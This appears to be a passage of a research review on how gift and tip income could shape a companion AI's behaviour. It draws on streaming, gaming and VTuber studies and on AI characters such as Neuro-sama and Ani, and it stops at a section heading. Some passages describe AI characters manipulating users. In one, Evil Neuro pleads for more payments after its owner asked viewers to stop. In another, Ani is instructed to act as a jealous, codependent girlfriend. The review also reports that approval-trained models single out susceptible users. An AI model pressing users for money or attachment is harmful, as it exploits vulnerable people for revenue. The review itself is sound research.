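Pocket Gamer's *Half of in-game revenue generated by just 0.15% of players* describes one month of older data on mobile games from the analytics company Swrve. The top 10% of payers supplied 50.8% of revenue. Spending among payers was less concentrated than in the hyper-Pareto games, where the top 1% of payers supplied 38%. The headline makes mobile games sound more unequal because its 0.15% is a share of all players, about 98.5% of whom paid nothing that month.

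PocketGamer.biz's *No gaming experience appeals to more than 26% of players globally* reports on a more recent survey, conducted by the consulting firm Bain in June 2026, of more than 5,300 gamers. The top 20% of spenders accounted for 73% of spending, while the most active 20% of players accounted for 59% of playing time. A system selected for revenue would therefore give even more weight to its top users than one selected for hours of use. The top spenders and the most active players may not be the same people, and respondents may have misremembered what they spent.

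The figures below use different definitions of a payer and cover very different periods, so they do not show which platform is the most unequal.

| Platform and period | People counted | Share of spending | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douyu, two weeks in 2016 | Gift buyers in 100 popular channels | Top 2.7%: 80.2% | Not reported |
| YouTube, 2017–2023 | Superchat senders, separately for each VTuber | Not reported | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
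| TikTok, one month in 2023 | Gift-givers to 84 top streamers | Top six people: at least about 10% | Not reported |
| Hyper-Pareto mobile games, 624 days | Paying players | Top 1%: about 38% | Not reported |
| Swrve's mobile games, one month | Paying players | Top 10%: 50.8% | Not reported |
| Bain survey, June 2026 | Gamers who spend money | Top 20%: 73% | Not reported |

### Concentration among streamers is a separate matter

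A few streamers also receive most of the income, but this does not show that a few viewers provide most of it. If 1,000 viewers each gave $10 to the same streamer, that streamer would receive all the income even though every viewer had paid the same amount.

*Monetization in online streaming platforms* (Houssard, Pilati and colleagues, 2023) analyzes leaked earnings of the 10,000 highest-paid Twitch streamers from August 2019 to October 2021. The Gini coefficient for earnings in this group was 0.57. For all 9.2 million streamers, including people who had streamed only once, the paper estimates a Gini of about 0.93. That estimate relies on a fitted curve because the leak did not cover most of those streamers.

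VTubers' incomes also became less equal, with their Gini coefficient rising from about 0.60 in 2018 to 0.75 in 2023, according to Zhao and colleagues. The average VTuber received $2,667 a month in Superchats, but the median was only $127, and a quarter never received any. Among the TikTok streamers that the ADM+S Centre monitored, the top earners made almost $64,000 in the month, compared with $12,600 for the streamer in 20th place and $3,500 for the one in 50th.

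How much of the spending comes from a few users matters more for a companion AI's objective than how much of the income goes to a few recipients. The company usually has no performers to pay, so the distribution among recipients would matter only if outside creators earned a share of gifts.

Houssard and colleagues found that Twitch streamers with higher revenue earned less per hour of viewing. The lowest-earning fifth in their sample had about 17 paying subscribers per 1,000 followers, compared with eight for the highest-earning fifth. Smaller streamers can give each viewer more attention, and that closeness may make people more willing to pay.

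### What is known about companion apps

The best spending figures for companion apps come from MiniMax, which makes Talkie and Xingye. In the first nine months of 2025, 1.39 million people paid for something in the apps. That equals about 7% of the apps' average monthly users, but a smaller share of everyone who used them in that period. MiniMax does not break down spending by user.

Subscriptions supplied 87% of what users paid the companion apps directly, and top-ups supplied the other 13%. Even if the top 1% of payers had bought every top-up, they would have supplied only 13% of user payments, plus whatever they spent on subscriptions. That is probably well below the 38% in hyper-Pareto games. By this rough estimate, heavy spenders seem to have limited influence on these apps' income now.

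People may pay much more when an app sells live interactions. Bamboo Works' *Milian runs a dating app* reports that Milian, the Chinese company that owns the dating app Yidui, earned 98.8% of its 2025 revenue from virtual items and interactive functions. It averaged 1.2 million paying users a month, or 11.6% of its monthly users. Its total revenue was 4.12 billion yuan, so paying users spent an average of about 280 yuan ($40) a month on these features.

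Paying users of Talkie and Xingye spent an average of $5.40 over nine months. Users of the dating app Milian spent about seven times that in a single month. But people on a dating app pay in the hope of meeting someone who might love them back, so they may see less reason to spend that much on an AI character.

Livestream gifts also depend partly on an audience, which a private chat with a companion lacks. On Douyu, 72% of gift-givers were more likely to send a gift in a minute when another viewer had already sent one. Some may have been reacting to the same exciting moment in the stream rather than to each other.

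### Who the heavy spenders are

Some heavy spenders may be wealthy enthusiasts, and *Cracking the Code* acknowledges that a player who spends tens of thousands of dollars may be able to afford it. None of the transaction studies recorded income, so they cannot show whether heavy spenders could afford what they spent. Concentrated spending also does not prove harm by itself, because $50,000 may matter little to a millionaire while $500 could leave someone else unable to pay the rent.

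Viewers' enthusiasm is easier to see in the data than their wealth. Zhao and colleagues found that, for the median VTuber, 14% of loyal viewers and 22% of members sent Superchats, compared with 5% of all chatters. But a higher share of regular viewers does not always mean a higher share of payers. VTubers from the two largest agencies had a lower share of loyal viewers than independent VTubers but a higher share of payers.

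None of these studies measured loneliness, so it is unknown whether heavy spenders are unusually lonely. More than half of VTuber members subscribed to only one VTuber, which could reflect a close parasocial bond or a limited budget. Over 40% of members left within a month, although a few stayed for more than four years.

Yu and colleagues found that when the Asian gaming platform gave out more free stickers, weekly payments rose by nearly the same amount for male streamers (1,813 units) and female streamers (1,771 units). This is weak evidence against the stereotype of lonely men paying women for attention, since the study measured a response to one policy on a gaming site and not viewers' reasons for paying.

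The evidence for gambling problems is stronger, but it comes from games. Zendle and colleagues cite surveys that link problem gambling to buying loot boxes, which are paid bundles of random items. They also cite an earlier study by Zendle, which found that problem gamblers spent less in the game *Heroes of the Storm* after loot boxes were removed. That study is more informative than a survey because it compared spending before and after the change.

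Loot boxes are much closer to Xingye's gacha cards than to ordinary gifts, whose buyers know what they are getting. TikTok battles add competition and time pressure, but the monitoring did not test whether the people who spent the most on them had gambling problems. The high spending in simulated casino games does not answer that question either, because the transaction data contain no information about the players' mental health.

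Minors are the hardest group to count. Some of the most skewed games had low age ratings, but a rating doesn't show who pays. Zendle and colleagues cite a news report about a six-year-old in Connecticut who spent more than $16,000 on an iPad game with his mother's credit card. Payment records could make such a child look like an adult heavy spender. The Ipsos survey doesn't help here because it excluded everyone under 18. Individual cases, including a court case over tips from a 17-year-old, show that minors can be heavy spenders, but not how much of the industry's revenue comes from children.

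## What streamers do to earn gifts, and how gift income changes them

Streamers tend to earn more gifts when they show emotion and have a crowd watching. In interviews, streamers who want gifts describe performing less, talking to viewers more and paying special attention to the people who give. These streamers are the closest human parallel to a companion AI whose objective includes gift income. However, most of the evidence comes from Chinese-language platforms, and some effects depend on an audience, which a private chat doesn't have.

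### Showing emotion

Viewers give more when a streamer looks happy or surprised. *The impact of streamer emotions on viewer gifting behavior* (Xi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared 358,002 gift records with about 1,810 hours of video from entertainment streams, using software to detect emotions in the streamers' faces. Sadness sometimes raised giving too. Loyal viewers responded more strongly to the emotions that raised giving and less strongly to those that lowered it.

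The result for sadness fits the prediction that gift income favors characters who seem to need something. But it is only a correlation, and doesn't show that a streamer who looked sad every night would keep earning. The result for happiness is also hard to interpret because streamers smile when they receive gifts, so part of the correlation may come from gifts causing smiles.

Lin, Yao and Chen (2021), in *Happiness Begets Money*, tried to separate the two directions by looking at which came first. They used minute-by-minute data from 1,450 livestreams and a panel vector autoregression, a model that predicts each measure from the recent past of all the measures. Simplified to a single earlier minute, the part of the model that predicts tips looks like this:

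tips now = a × tips a minute ago + b × streamer's happiness a minute ago + c × viewers' emotion and activity a minute ago + error

If b is positive, a happier streamer tends to receive more tips in the next minute, even after controlling for earlier tips. Lin and colleagues found that happier streamers received more tips and that streamers smiled more when viewers were more active. But these effects were pronounced only after a stream had been running for a while, and only for streamers with more experience, more past tips or more popular past streams.

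The order of events is better evidence than a simple correlation, but something else, such as an exciting moment in a game, could cause both a streamer's smile and the gifts that arrive a minute later.

Constant cheerfulness may not be the most profitable approach. Chen, Ji and Lin (2023), in *The Impact of Emotional Diversity on Tipping in Live Streaming*, found that streamers who showed more varied emotions received more tips, especially if they were experienced. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Do Larger Audiences Generate Greater Revenues Under Pay What You Want?*, found no significant link between how positive a streamer's expression was and the tips that followed. None of the 153 streamers they studied was a major star, so the result may be consistent with smiles increasing tips only for established performers.

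The effect of emotion also depends on how a streamer makes money. *Why livestreamers should sell their products with a poker face* (Ballings, Bharadwaj and Naik) reports that when streamers sell products, smiling makes viewers less likely to buy. QUT (2026), an Australian university, reports that sudden shifts of emotion also reduce product sales, and that the risk to sales is greatest in the three minutes after a shift. Streamers therefore have a reason to be expressive if they live on gifts, but to stay calm if they earn commissions.

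These emotional effects don't obviously require an audience. A companion AI can sound delighted or sad in private, but none of these studies tested whether the effects hold when a viewer is alone with the performer.

### How other viewers affect giving

The evidence on audiences is better because Lu and colleagues ran an experiment. In August and September 2016, they randomly divided streamers on a Chinese app into three groups. After the first ten minutes of each stream, the app added fake viewers to two of the groups, at an average of two or four a minute. The fake viewers were dormant accounts that raised the displayed viewer count but never chatted or sent gifts.

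| Average per minute of streaming | No fake viewers | Two added a minute | Four added a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers displayed | 10 | 84 | 155 |
| Real viewers | 10.0 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Total tips | 0.61 yuan | 1.03 yuan | 1.15 yuan |
| Tips per real viewer | 0.052 yuan | 0.069 yuan | 0.059 yuan |

An experiment added a random number of fake viewers to the audience counts displayed on streams, so it supports a causal claim about how the displayed count affects tips. Each additional displayed viewer raised tips by about 0.01 yuan a minute, or 1% of the average, partly because fake viewers attracted real ones (about one for every 50) and partly because each real viewer gave more. The effect shrank as the displayed audience grew and turned negative above 567 viewers.

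Lu and colleagues conclude that people give partly to look good in front of others. If so, thanking givers publicly should make a large audience more valuable to a streamer, because more people hear the thanks. The researchers used speech recognition to count words such as "welcome" and "thank you", which streamers said about six times a minute. Streamers who used these words one standard deviation more often gained about 10% more from a larger audience. This part of the study is exploratory, because streamers chose when to thank people.

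A private chat would lose the benefit of a larger audience, but people would probably still give. The streams without fake viewers averaged only ten real viewers and still brought in tips.

*Crowding-Out in Content Monetization Under Pay What You Want* (2025) describes an experiment in which fake viewers on a popular Chinese platform sent streamers tips of random sizes at random times. The extra tips made streamers look happier, but real viewers tipped less, chatted less and left sooner than viewers of streams without the fake tips.

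This drop came mainly from people who had tipped heavily before the experiment. Likes, which the platform shows without names, did not fall. Both results suggest that heavy tippers were competing for status and lost interest when someone else took it. They seem to want other viewers to watch without competing.

Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business suggests that platforms could split crowded streams into smaller sessions, so that fewer heavy tippers compete in each. A private chat would remove both the competition and the audience a heavy spender might impress. The experiments don't show which change would affect a companion company's income more.

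These results seem to conflict with the records from Douyu, where most gift-givers were more likely to give just after someone else had. Exciting moments in the stream could explain this, but so could contests, where another fan's gift helps the same side win and so may encourage people to give rather than put them off.

Receiving a gift can also lead viewers to give. On Twitch, viewers can buy channel subscriptions for one another, and they usually let the platform choose the recipients at random. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming*, used this random selection as a natural experiment. Using data from two weeks in September 2022, they compared 6,130 nonsubscribers who received a gift with 255,943 nonsubscribers who had chatted within 15 minutes of the same gifts but received nothing.

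The recipients' odds of later giving someone else a subscription were 2.73 times those of the others, but few people in either group did so. The model's coefficients imply a probability of about 0.7% for recipients and 0.3% for the others in a typical stream.

The type of gift also mattered, as odds ratios calculated from the paper's coefficients show:

- **Number of recipients.** Being the only recipient multiplied the odds of giving by about 4.3, while receiving one of several subscriptions given at once multiplied them by about 2.5.
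- **Frequency of giving.** Gifts from the most frequent givers multiplied the odds by only about 1.7, compared with 3.0 for gifts from people who gave moderately often.

The 2025 paper says that people who received gifts from frequent givers were less likely to give than people who received nothing, but its coefficients imply that they were still more likely to give. The abstract of the published version, by Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), says only that the effect of such gifts was weaker.

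The evidence for a causal effect is fairly strong. The two groups had chatted and donated at similar rates beforehand, although the draw is not fully random because Twitch's algorithm gives some viewers priority. The study leaves out viewers who never chatted.

This effect needs other viewers, so it would disappear in a private chat. It also may not increase direct donations to the streamer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which Twitch users who received a subscription gave more to other viewers but did not donate more to the streamer. A companion that gave its user a free present could make the user feel indebted to the character itself, but the Twitch data don't cover that case.

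### What viewers say they are paying for

Most people who send gifts say they are rewarding good content, but many also want attention. *Understanding How Digital Gifting Influences Social Interaction on Live Streams* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 357 people in China who often watched livestreams. Of the 253 who had paid for gifts, 69.7% said they gave because they liked the content, such as a well-sung song or a skillful game. Attention from the streamer or other viewers was a motive for 53% of viewers. Smaller groups mentioned the streamer's manners, charm or looks (23%) or a wish to show support (13.3%). People could give more than one reason.

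Viewers wanted different kinds of attention. One man enjoyed standing out from other viewers and hearing the streamer call his name. Another hoped expensive gifts would help him have "an intimate relationship with the streamer." A companion AI could seem intimate more easily than a streamer who has a crowd to entertain.

Gifts also give viewers influence over the content. Streamers often do what a giver suggests if the gift is large enough, and some set a minimum price for choosing a song. Some gifts add effects to the video, such as an animated finger that pokes the streamer's face. One viewer had sent that gift 3,389 times.

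Survey respondents who spent more on gifts tended to be older, earn more and watch for longer. This suggests that many bigger spenders can afford what they give, which the transaction records could not show. But respondents gave an average of only about $9 per stream, so the survey probably reached few of the heaviest spenders.

Men more often based the size of a gift on their interaction with the streamer (23.5%, compared with 9.6% of women), while women more often considered their own finances (37%, compared with 21.5% of men).

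Qiu and Klug (2021) interviewed 12 women who sent gifts to young male streamers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for *Motivations and Expectations for Virtual Gift-Giving in Douyin Live Streams*. Friendship and concern were more prominent in these interviews, and all the women said they expected nothing in return. They appreciated small gestures, such as a blown kiss, but most considered themselves fans and never expected to become the streamer's friend. They preferred frequent small gifts to occasional large ones, but still spent a lot overall and put gifts ahead of other leisure purchases.

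One woman sent gifts worth up to 588 yuan (about $90) to cheer up a streamer who seemed exhausted. A respondent in Lee and colleagues' survey gave because they thought a six-hour stream must have been tiring. Signs of tiredness can therefore bring in money. Human streamers usually have to work long hours before these signs are genuine, while a companion AI could claim to be tired at any time.

Qiu and Klug also describe "friend-making halls", where several streamers appear together and viewers who send gifts can receive personal phone calls or a streamer's contact details on the messaging app WeChat. Viewers there sometimes did think of the streamers as friends. The halls are the closest of these arrangements to a companion app, because the audience matters less once the relationship moves to private calls and messages.

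Viewers may not know or admit why they give. Paying for good singing is more respectable than paying for attention. Streamers' experiences suggest that attention matters more than the survey answers imply.

### From performing to interacting

For *I Love the Feeling of Being on Stage, but I Become Greedy*, Wang, Lee and Fu (2019) interviewed 13 streamers on Mandarin-language platforms between November 2017 and March 2018, and also watched their streams. Eleven of the streamers were women, all streamed part-time, and most sang, danced or chatted. Three received gifts worth at least $5,000 a month. The other ten had received an average of about $300 over the previous two months.

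Twelve of the 13 streamers spent most of their time on air interacting with viewers, and all of them valued interaction more than improving their performances. A professional cellist said that if she kept playing without talking, viewers would stop sending gifts or leave. One streamer who sang and danced sometimes stopped mid-song to respond to viewers. Another, a professional dancer, had rarely danced to K-pop but switched to it because her viewers liked it more than her usual styles.

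These accounts fit poorly with Lee and colleagues' survey, in which most givers said they were rewarding good content. Both could be partly right, since a good song might attract someone who then stays for the conversation. But a system that learned from gifts would do more of whatever people paid for, even if they gave researchers a different reason for paying.

Streamers often found gifts hard to predict. The dancer who switched to K-pop sometimes prepared original material and received nothing, and at other times did nothing special and received more than she expected. Unlike a companion company, each streamer has only her own shows to learn from.

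Gifts also changed why people streamed. Many of the 13 streamers had wanted to perform or build a career in entertainment, and were pleased that they could earn money from it. Over time, the value of the gifts became a measure of success. One of the three top earners said, "I became greedy," because she wanted more gifts even when her income was very high. She had tried playing the ukulele and reading tarot cards to offer something different, but eventually got tired and stopped streaming. Another streamer described the work as 70% job and 30% fun, and sometimes wanted to skip her scheduled streams.

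Wang and colleagues take these accounts to mean that money displaced the enjoyment of performing. The interviews can't establish how much of the change gifts caused, because the study had no comparison group of streamers without gifts, and people often tire of a routine for other reasons. The researchers also found participants through personal referrals, so the 13 participants may not be typical.

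### Cultivating the people who give

The streamers also paid more attention to their best givers. They usually remembered who gave often or generously, greeted those people when they joined, and sometimes exchanged private messages with them after a stream. One 21-year-old student told viewers they could get to know her better in a private chat group once they had given a certain amount. She also made cards by hand each month for her ten biggest givers.

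The same student preferred ten cheap gifts on ten different days to one expensive gift. Several streamers encouraged small, frequent gifts because viewers could not afford large ones for long. Small gifts also make giving a habit, which suits a streamer who wants a steady income.

Streamers were cautious about asking for money. Many considered direct requests inappropriate or feared getting a bad reputation across the platform. Even so, Wang and colleagues saw streamers ask quite often, and asking seemed to work as long as they did not overdo it. Lee and colleagues found that 11 viewers had given because a streamer asked, but several others said repeated requests put them off.

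Streamers often found an excuse to ask for gifts. They asked just after finishing a song, or had their volunteer moderators ask for them. Platform contests gave them another reason to ask, and all 13 streamers said that asking viewers to help them reach a milestone was effective. During a contest for musicians, a cellist told her viewers exactly which gift counted toward her score.

Favoring givers could also cause trouble, because everyone else was watching. Two streamers tried to include everybody, one of them because viewers who felt ignored might move to another stream. But another streamer worried that givers would think it unfair if nongivers received the same attention. A companion AI would avoid this problem because its chats are private.

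### Agencies that manage closeness

None of the 13 streamers belonged to a guild, an agency that signs streamers and manages their work. Zhang, Xiang and Hao studied guilds on Chinese platforms and found that the guilds put gift income ahead of community and mutual relationships.

Drawing on Zhang and colleagues' research, Wang and colleagues report that guilds usually control both a streamer's content and her interactions with viewers. The guilds judge her by the value of the gifts she receives and base her salary on it. Streamers have to repeat profitable activities, such as broadcasting with another streamer, many times a day. Some may owe large sums if they try to break their contracts.

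Under this system, streamers came to treat their relationships with viewers as assets. They put less effort into giving something back than independent streamers, who also wanted gifts. Leaderboards added to the pressure by encouraging everyone to adopt similar practices.

The comparison suggests that management focused on gifts makes closeness more commercial, but it doesn't prove it, because people who care most about money may be more likely to join a guild. Zhang and colleagues' study is also exploratory, though its streamers had worked on 14 platforms, so the findings don't reflect only one company's rules.

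A guild is probably the nearest human equivalent to the company behind a companion AI. It can compare many performers, find which behavior earns the most, and tell the others to adopt it. The main difference is that a guild has to get its performers to comply.

### Where streamers draw the line

Many of the independent streamers limited how close they let viewers get. Most kept viewers off their private social media accounts. The dancer who switched to K-pop avoided calling her viewers "friends", in case they expected to connect on Facebook, but thought "fans" sounded too distant. She did not believe she could have a balanced friendship with people who sent her gifts. The student with the private chat group closed it after one man kept sending her images and told her he was fighting for a better future for the two of them.

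Some streamers felt guilty about the money. One told viewers who were short of money that month that they did not need to send her anything. Another mailed souvenirs from her travels to people who had saved up to buy her gifts. The cellist said she would be seriously concerned if she received gifts without repaying them. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which some streamers who promote traditional culture disliked gifts because they wanted to treat everyone equally, including people who could not pay.

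Some limits also benefited the streamers. Avoiding constant requests protected a streamer's reputation, and keeping some distance from one viewer prevented the others from feeling left out. A system optimized only for income might learn those limits too, at least if it had an audience. But income would give it no reason to tell a viewer who was short of money to stop giving, unless that viewer was likely to give more later as a result.

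Gift income therefore seems to favor streamers who react expressively, thank people often, interact constantly, find acceptable excuses to ask for money, and offer more access to those who pay. Shame and fatigue limit these habits, but they can also change who stays on the platform. If the people most uncomfortable with asking for gifts quit first, the remaining streamers will be more willing to ask, even if no one's character has changed. No study reviewed here followed streamers long enough to measure this effect.

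## AI characters that already receive tips or sell intimacy

The best-documented AI character that earns tips is Neuro-sama, a Twitch streamer that runs on a language model. Viewers pay to steer what it talks about, which changes the text the model reads, but there is no public evidence that their payments are used as a training signal. On OnlyFans, payment mainly affects how much attention a customer gets from the people or software writing in a creator's name. Users of Ani, an animated companion from Elon Musk's company xAI, pay for access to the character.

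### How Neuro-sama works and who controls it

A British programmer who goes by Vedal built Neuro-sama in 2018 to play the rhythm game *osu!* and relaunched it in December 2022 as a talking streamer with an animated avatar. A language model replies to viewers' chat messages and a text-to-speech program reads the replies aloud, according to Wilkins in *The Most Popular Streamer on Twitch Is Now an AI-Powered Entity*. The channel has a second character, Evil Neuro, which Vedal presents as a twin sister with its own voice and personality.

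Most VTubers have a human performer, whom Japanese fans call the *nakanohito*. The performer decides how to react to a gift and can refuse a request. *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (2026) explains that the character ends if the performer leaves, and fans argue over whether the same performer with a new avatar is still the same VTuber. Neuro-sama is an AI with no performer who could leave, and its developer, Vedal, can change its model, voice and avatar while keeping the name, channel and audience.

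Vedal also decides what the character may say and do. After Neuro-sama denied the Holocaust on stream in December 2022, he said he had improved its filters and started selecting its training data by hand. Twitch still banned the channel for two weeks. A fan quoted in Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) recalls that Vedal removed a sound effect because the characters kept spamming it, and that memory upgrades let them keep a joke going for weeks.

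Hand-picked training data could pass viewers' tastes on to the model, since Vedal sees which moments please them. But he has declined to explain how the speech model works, so outsiders cannot tell whether income affects his choices. Tubefilter reports that he built the system independently with Unity, C# and Python, but little can be inferred from this about how he trained the model.

### What a paid message buys

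*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of Neuro-sama's paying fans. It draws on a survey of 334 fans, interviews with 12, and chat logs from ordinary talk streams by Neuro-sama and two human VTubers, Filian and Camila. The logs include messages to which viewers had attached Bits, Twitch's currency.

In one stream, Neuro-sama was talking about its ability to remember when a viewer paid 500 Bits, worth $5 to the channel, to ask what it remembered about them. The character then started asking viewers their birthdays and "remembering" them. However, the model receives information about payments only if the software passes it on. Vedal has warned donors on his Twitch channel page that Neuro-sama could not read donation alerts.

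A paid message of this kind works as a prompt. In the notation π(y | x), where model π gives reply y in conversation x, the payment adds a line to x but does not change π. Payments could also affect π if Vedal later trained on the recorded conversations, but he is not known to have done so.

Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify each paid message, using the 30 seconds of video before and after it. The model classified 85% of the messages sent to Neuro-sama as attempts to direct the stream, such as questions or commands. It classified more than half of those sent to human VTubers as reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. One researcher checked 50 messages and agreed with every label.

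The rates below are calculated from the study's counts:

| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of streaming | 20.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Chat messages | 550,628 | 328,645 | 201,511 |
| Paid messages | 838 | 278 | 282 |
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| Paid messages per 10,000 chat messages | 15 | 8 | 14 |

Neuro-sama received more than three times as many paid messages per hour as either human streamer. Much of this gap comes from its busier chat, because it received only slightly more paid messages per chat message than Camila, one of the two humans. A larger share of its chatters paid (1.59%, against 1.18% and 0.83% for the humans), but all three shares are low.

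Ye and colleagues conclude that fans of human VTubers pay mostly to react, while Neuro-sama's fans pay to control the show. The difference may be smaller than that, because questions and commands were also the largest category in Neuro-sama's free chat, at 26%. Paying fans may want the same things as other viewers and be paying for a better chance of an answer, since a free question is easy to miss when more than seven messages arrive every second. Lee and colleagues found that human streamers sell influence too, in a survey of Chinese viewers who had paid to choose songs.

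The comparison also includes only two human VTubers, and one of them, Camila, has recorded a song with Neuro-sama, so their audiences probably overlap. It excludes special events in order to compare ordinary streams. But 68% of the paying fans in the study's survey said they paid mainly on special occasions, so the logs leave out the times when many fans spend.

Neuro-sama's income from paid messages varied less from stream to stream than that of the human VTubers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.24 compared with 0.35 and 0.41. The coefficient measures how evenly income was spread across streams, not across viewers, so it would also be low for a channel that earned the same amount every night from the same three people. The study does not report how much of the income came from the top payers.

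### What the channel earns

Most of Neuro-sama's known income comes from subscriptions that viewers buy for one another. They buy many of these during a "subathon", an event in which each new subscription adds time to the countdown to the end of the stream. Twitch adds a second incentive with the Hype Train, a meter that climbs through levels as long as viewers keep buying Bits and subscriptions.

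In January 2026, a Hype Train on Vedal's channel reached a record level 126 and made the channel the most subscribed on Twitch at the time. Wilkins counted 165,268 active subscriptions and cited an estimate by the gaming site Dexerto that they brought in at least $400,000 a month, which is about what Vedal would receive if he kept half of each $5 subscription.

"A month" is misleading, though, because gift subscriptions expire unless someone renews them, and Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel* estimates that about 158,000 of the subscriptions were gifts. *AI as Entertainment* (2026) describes the 165,268 as "actively paying subscribers", but only a few thousand had bought their own subscriptions.

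The count kept rising for a few days, to more than 328,900, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record*. Horetski (2026) reported in *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* that the human streamer Jynxzi had retaken first place by January 26 with 81,676 subscribers. If the two outlets counted subscriptions in the same way, Vedal's total had dropped by at least three-quarters.

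The paid messages that steer the character bring in only a small part of what the channel earns on its biggest days. Tubefilter estimated that an earlier record Hype Train, on January 1, 2025, earned Vedal more than $200,000. Bits supplied about $12,000 of that, or at most 6%. Gifted subscriptions mostly extend the event and raise its meter.

People other than Vedal also helped set these records. In 2025, a promotion by the video game *Valorant* supplied more than 18,000 of the 84,904 subscriptions. In 2026, Camila encouraged viewers with promises that included commissioning a new avatar for Neuro-sama. The sums are therefore weak evidence of how much a language model could earn by itself.

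Running the characters costs between $1,000 and $7,000 a month, according to figures from Vedal's streams that Spilled.gg cites. Even at $7,000 a month, one Hype Train could pay for more than two years of running them.

### A character that asks for more

After the channel became the third most subscribed in Twitch's history, Vedal joined Evil Neuro on stream and asked viewers to "give it a rest", because they had already given more than he and the characters needed. Evil Neuro objected, asking "Please can we raise the timer, just a little bit?" and suggesting that stopping there would be cruel, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs. The Hype Train ended shortly afterwards at level 72, without setting another record.

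This plea closely resembles the begging that gift income might favor, but a language model playing Evil Neuro could produce it from context alone, without being trained on income. The conversation was about the timer, and the character often contradicts Vedal.

Human streamers sometimes tell viewers to stop giving because they feel guilty. Vedal, who owns the AI character, did so on its behalf. He runs the project himself and said he had enough money. A company with investors and a revenue target would have less reason to tell viewers to stop.

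In other ways, Neuro-sama doesn't fit well with the prediction that tips produce a needy flatterer. Vedal has described it as "quite chaotic" and prone to saying things that people wouldn't. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 90% of fans said the unpredictable atmosphere was important in attracting them, and 92% said the same of the fun interaction between the community and the AI. An insult on a livestream can entertain thousands of people at once, but in a private chat the only person watching is the one being insulted, so the same income might favor a gentler character there.

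Fans are still attached to Neuro-sama. About 70% of those surveyed called it a virtual friend and 69% an "electronic daughter", although 72% described it as a technical project. Of those who had paid, 81% wanted to express affection for the character and 77% wanted to support Vedal's work. The researchers recruited through fan groups and offered Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes, so these figures describe devoted fans.

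Sympathy seems to have deepened some of these attachments. During a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, many viewers felt the character had received less than its twin. One fan told the researchers that the controversy had made them a firm member of "the Swarm", as the community calls itself. An AI character can therefore gain loyalty by seeming neglected, even when everyone knows it is software. The study does not show whether those viewers later spent more.

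### Happiness, sadness and tips for virtual idols

A study of Chinese livestreams suggests that sadness earns less in tips when it comes from a virtual idol than from a human streamer. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Synchronicity of Emotion Between Steamers and Viewers Influence Consumption?*, compared streams by human streamers with streams by virtual idols, animated characters whose performers wear motion-capture equipment and use their own voices. They divided the streams into 5,952 intervals of 20 seconds, used software to detect emotion in the streamer's voice, and measured tips in the following interval.

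One of their models of tips, which includes both happiness and sadness, is, in simplified form:

log of tips = 0.082H + 0.318S + V × (0.110H − 0.259S) + other terms

H and S are the happiness and sadness in the voice, each on a scale from 0 to 1. V is 1 for a virtual idol and 0 for a human streamer. Adding the terms gives happiness a coefficient of 0.192 for virtual idols and 0.082 for human streamers. The coefficient for sadness is 0.059 for virtual idols and 0.318 for human streamers.

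Viewers' comments followed a similar pattern, matching the streamer's mood more closely for a virtual idol than for a human when the streamer sounded happy, but less closely when the streamer sounded sad. Duan and colleagues had expected human streamers to have the advantage for both emotions. They suggest that a sad avatar seems superficial because viewers do not connect it with a real life.

According to the abstract, virtual idols' sadness reduced spending. That holds in the model that leaves out happiness, with a combined coefficient of −0.080, but in the model with both emotions, sadness is linked to slightly higher tips. The safer conclusion is that sadness had little effect on tips to virtual idols. The data are also observational, and fans of animated characters may tip differently from other viewers.

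If the pattern holds for characters without a performer, gift income would favor delight over distress, at least on public streams. But the study is only an analogy for companion AI, because a real person voiced every idol in it. It therefore tested the effect of an animated appearance, and payment could change only what the performer chose to do.

### Paid messages in a creator's name

OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content, sells private attention more directly than Twitch does. Creators charge for subscriptions, accept tips and send messages containing locked photos or videos. They set the price customers pay to unlock each message. The site keeps 20% of what customers pay.

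Many successful creators have agencies message customers for them. The agencies employ "chatters", who pose as the creator. Chatters often use software that shows how much each customer has spent, so they can answer heavy spenders first and send them more expensive offers. Some agencies and creators also use language models to draft or send replies.

In 2024, customers filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against OnlyFans's parent company, Fenix, and several agencies. They alleged that they had paid to talk to particular creators but had unknowingly been talking to hired writers.

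Payment on these sites changes who gets attention and what the next message offers. There is no public evidence that an agency has trained a model on its sales, but agencies would have unusually good data for it. Each locked message has a price and a record of whether the customer opened it, which ties payment to a particular piece of writing. Livestream gifts are harder to trace to a cause, because the giver may be responding to the streamer, a rival fan or the timer.

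### Ani's affection score

xAI released Ani in its Grok app in July 2025. Musk announced it as a feature for people with a SuperGrok subscription, which cost $30 a month. The app kept an affection score that went up or down depending on what the user said to the character, and a high score unlocked more revealing clothes and more sexual conversation.

At launch, users paid for access to Ani, and conversation raised the score. This design rewards time and persistence, which suits a company that wants subscribers to stay, and spending more doesn't speed up intimacy. Feel Apps, by contrast, promotes gifts in *AI Chat Girlfriend* as a way to grow closer.

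The app can use Ani's score to change the avatar's clothes and the instructions the model receives without retraining the model. There is no public evidence that xAI trained Ani on subscription income.

Ani also had some of the traits that gift income might favor. Its instructions, which became public in 2025, were to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. Someone at xAI evidently wrote jealousy into a product sold for a flat monthly price, so jealousy in a companion does not by itself show that gifts shaped its objective.

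## Experiments that train or steer chatbots toward approval and attachment

Experiments with user feedback support part of the prediction about gift income. When a companion app chose replies that users were likely to react well to, more users were still using it a month later. In simulations, training on approval led models to treat a susceptible minority differently from everyone else. In a month-long trial, models steered to seek a relationship made people more attached without improving their wellbeing. But no published experiment appears to have trained a companion on payments, so these results concern approval, engagement and warmth rather than gifts.

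### How a reaction becomes a reward

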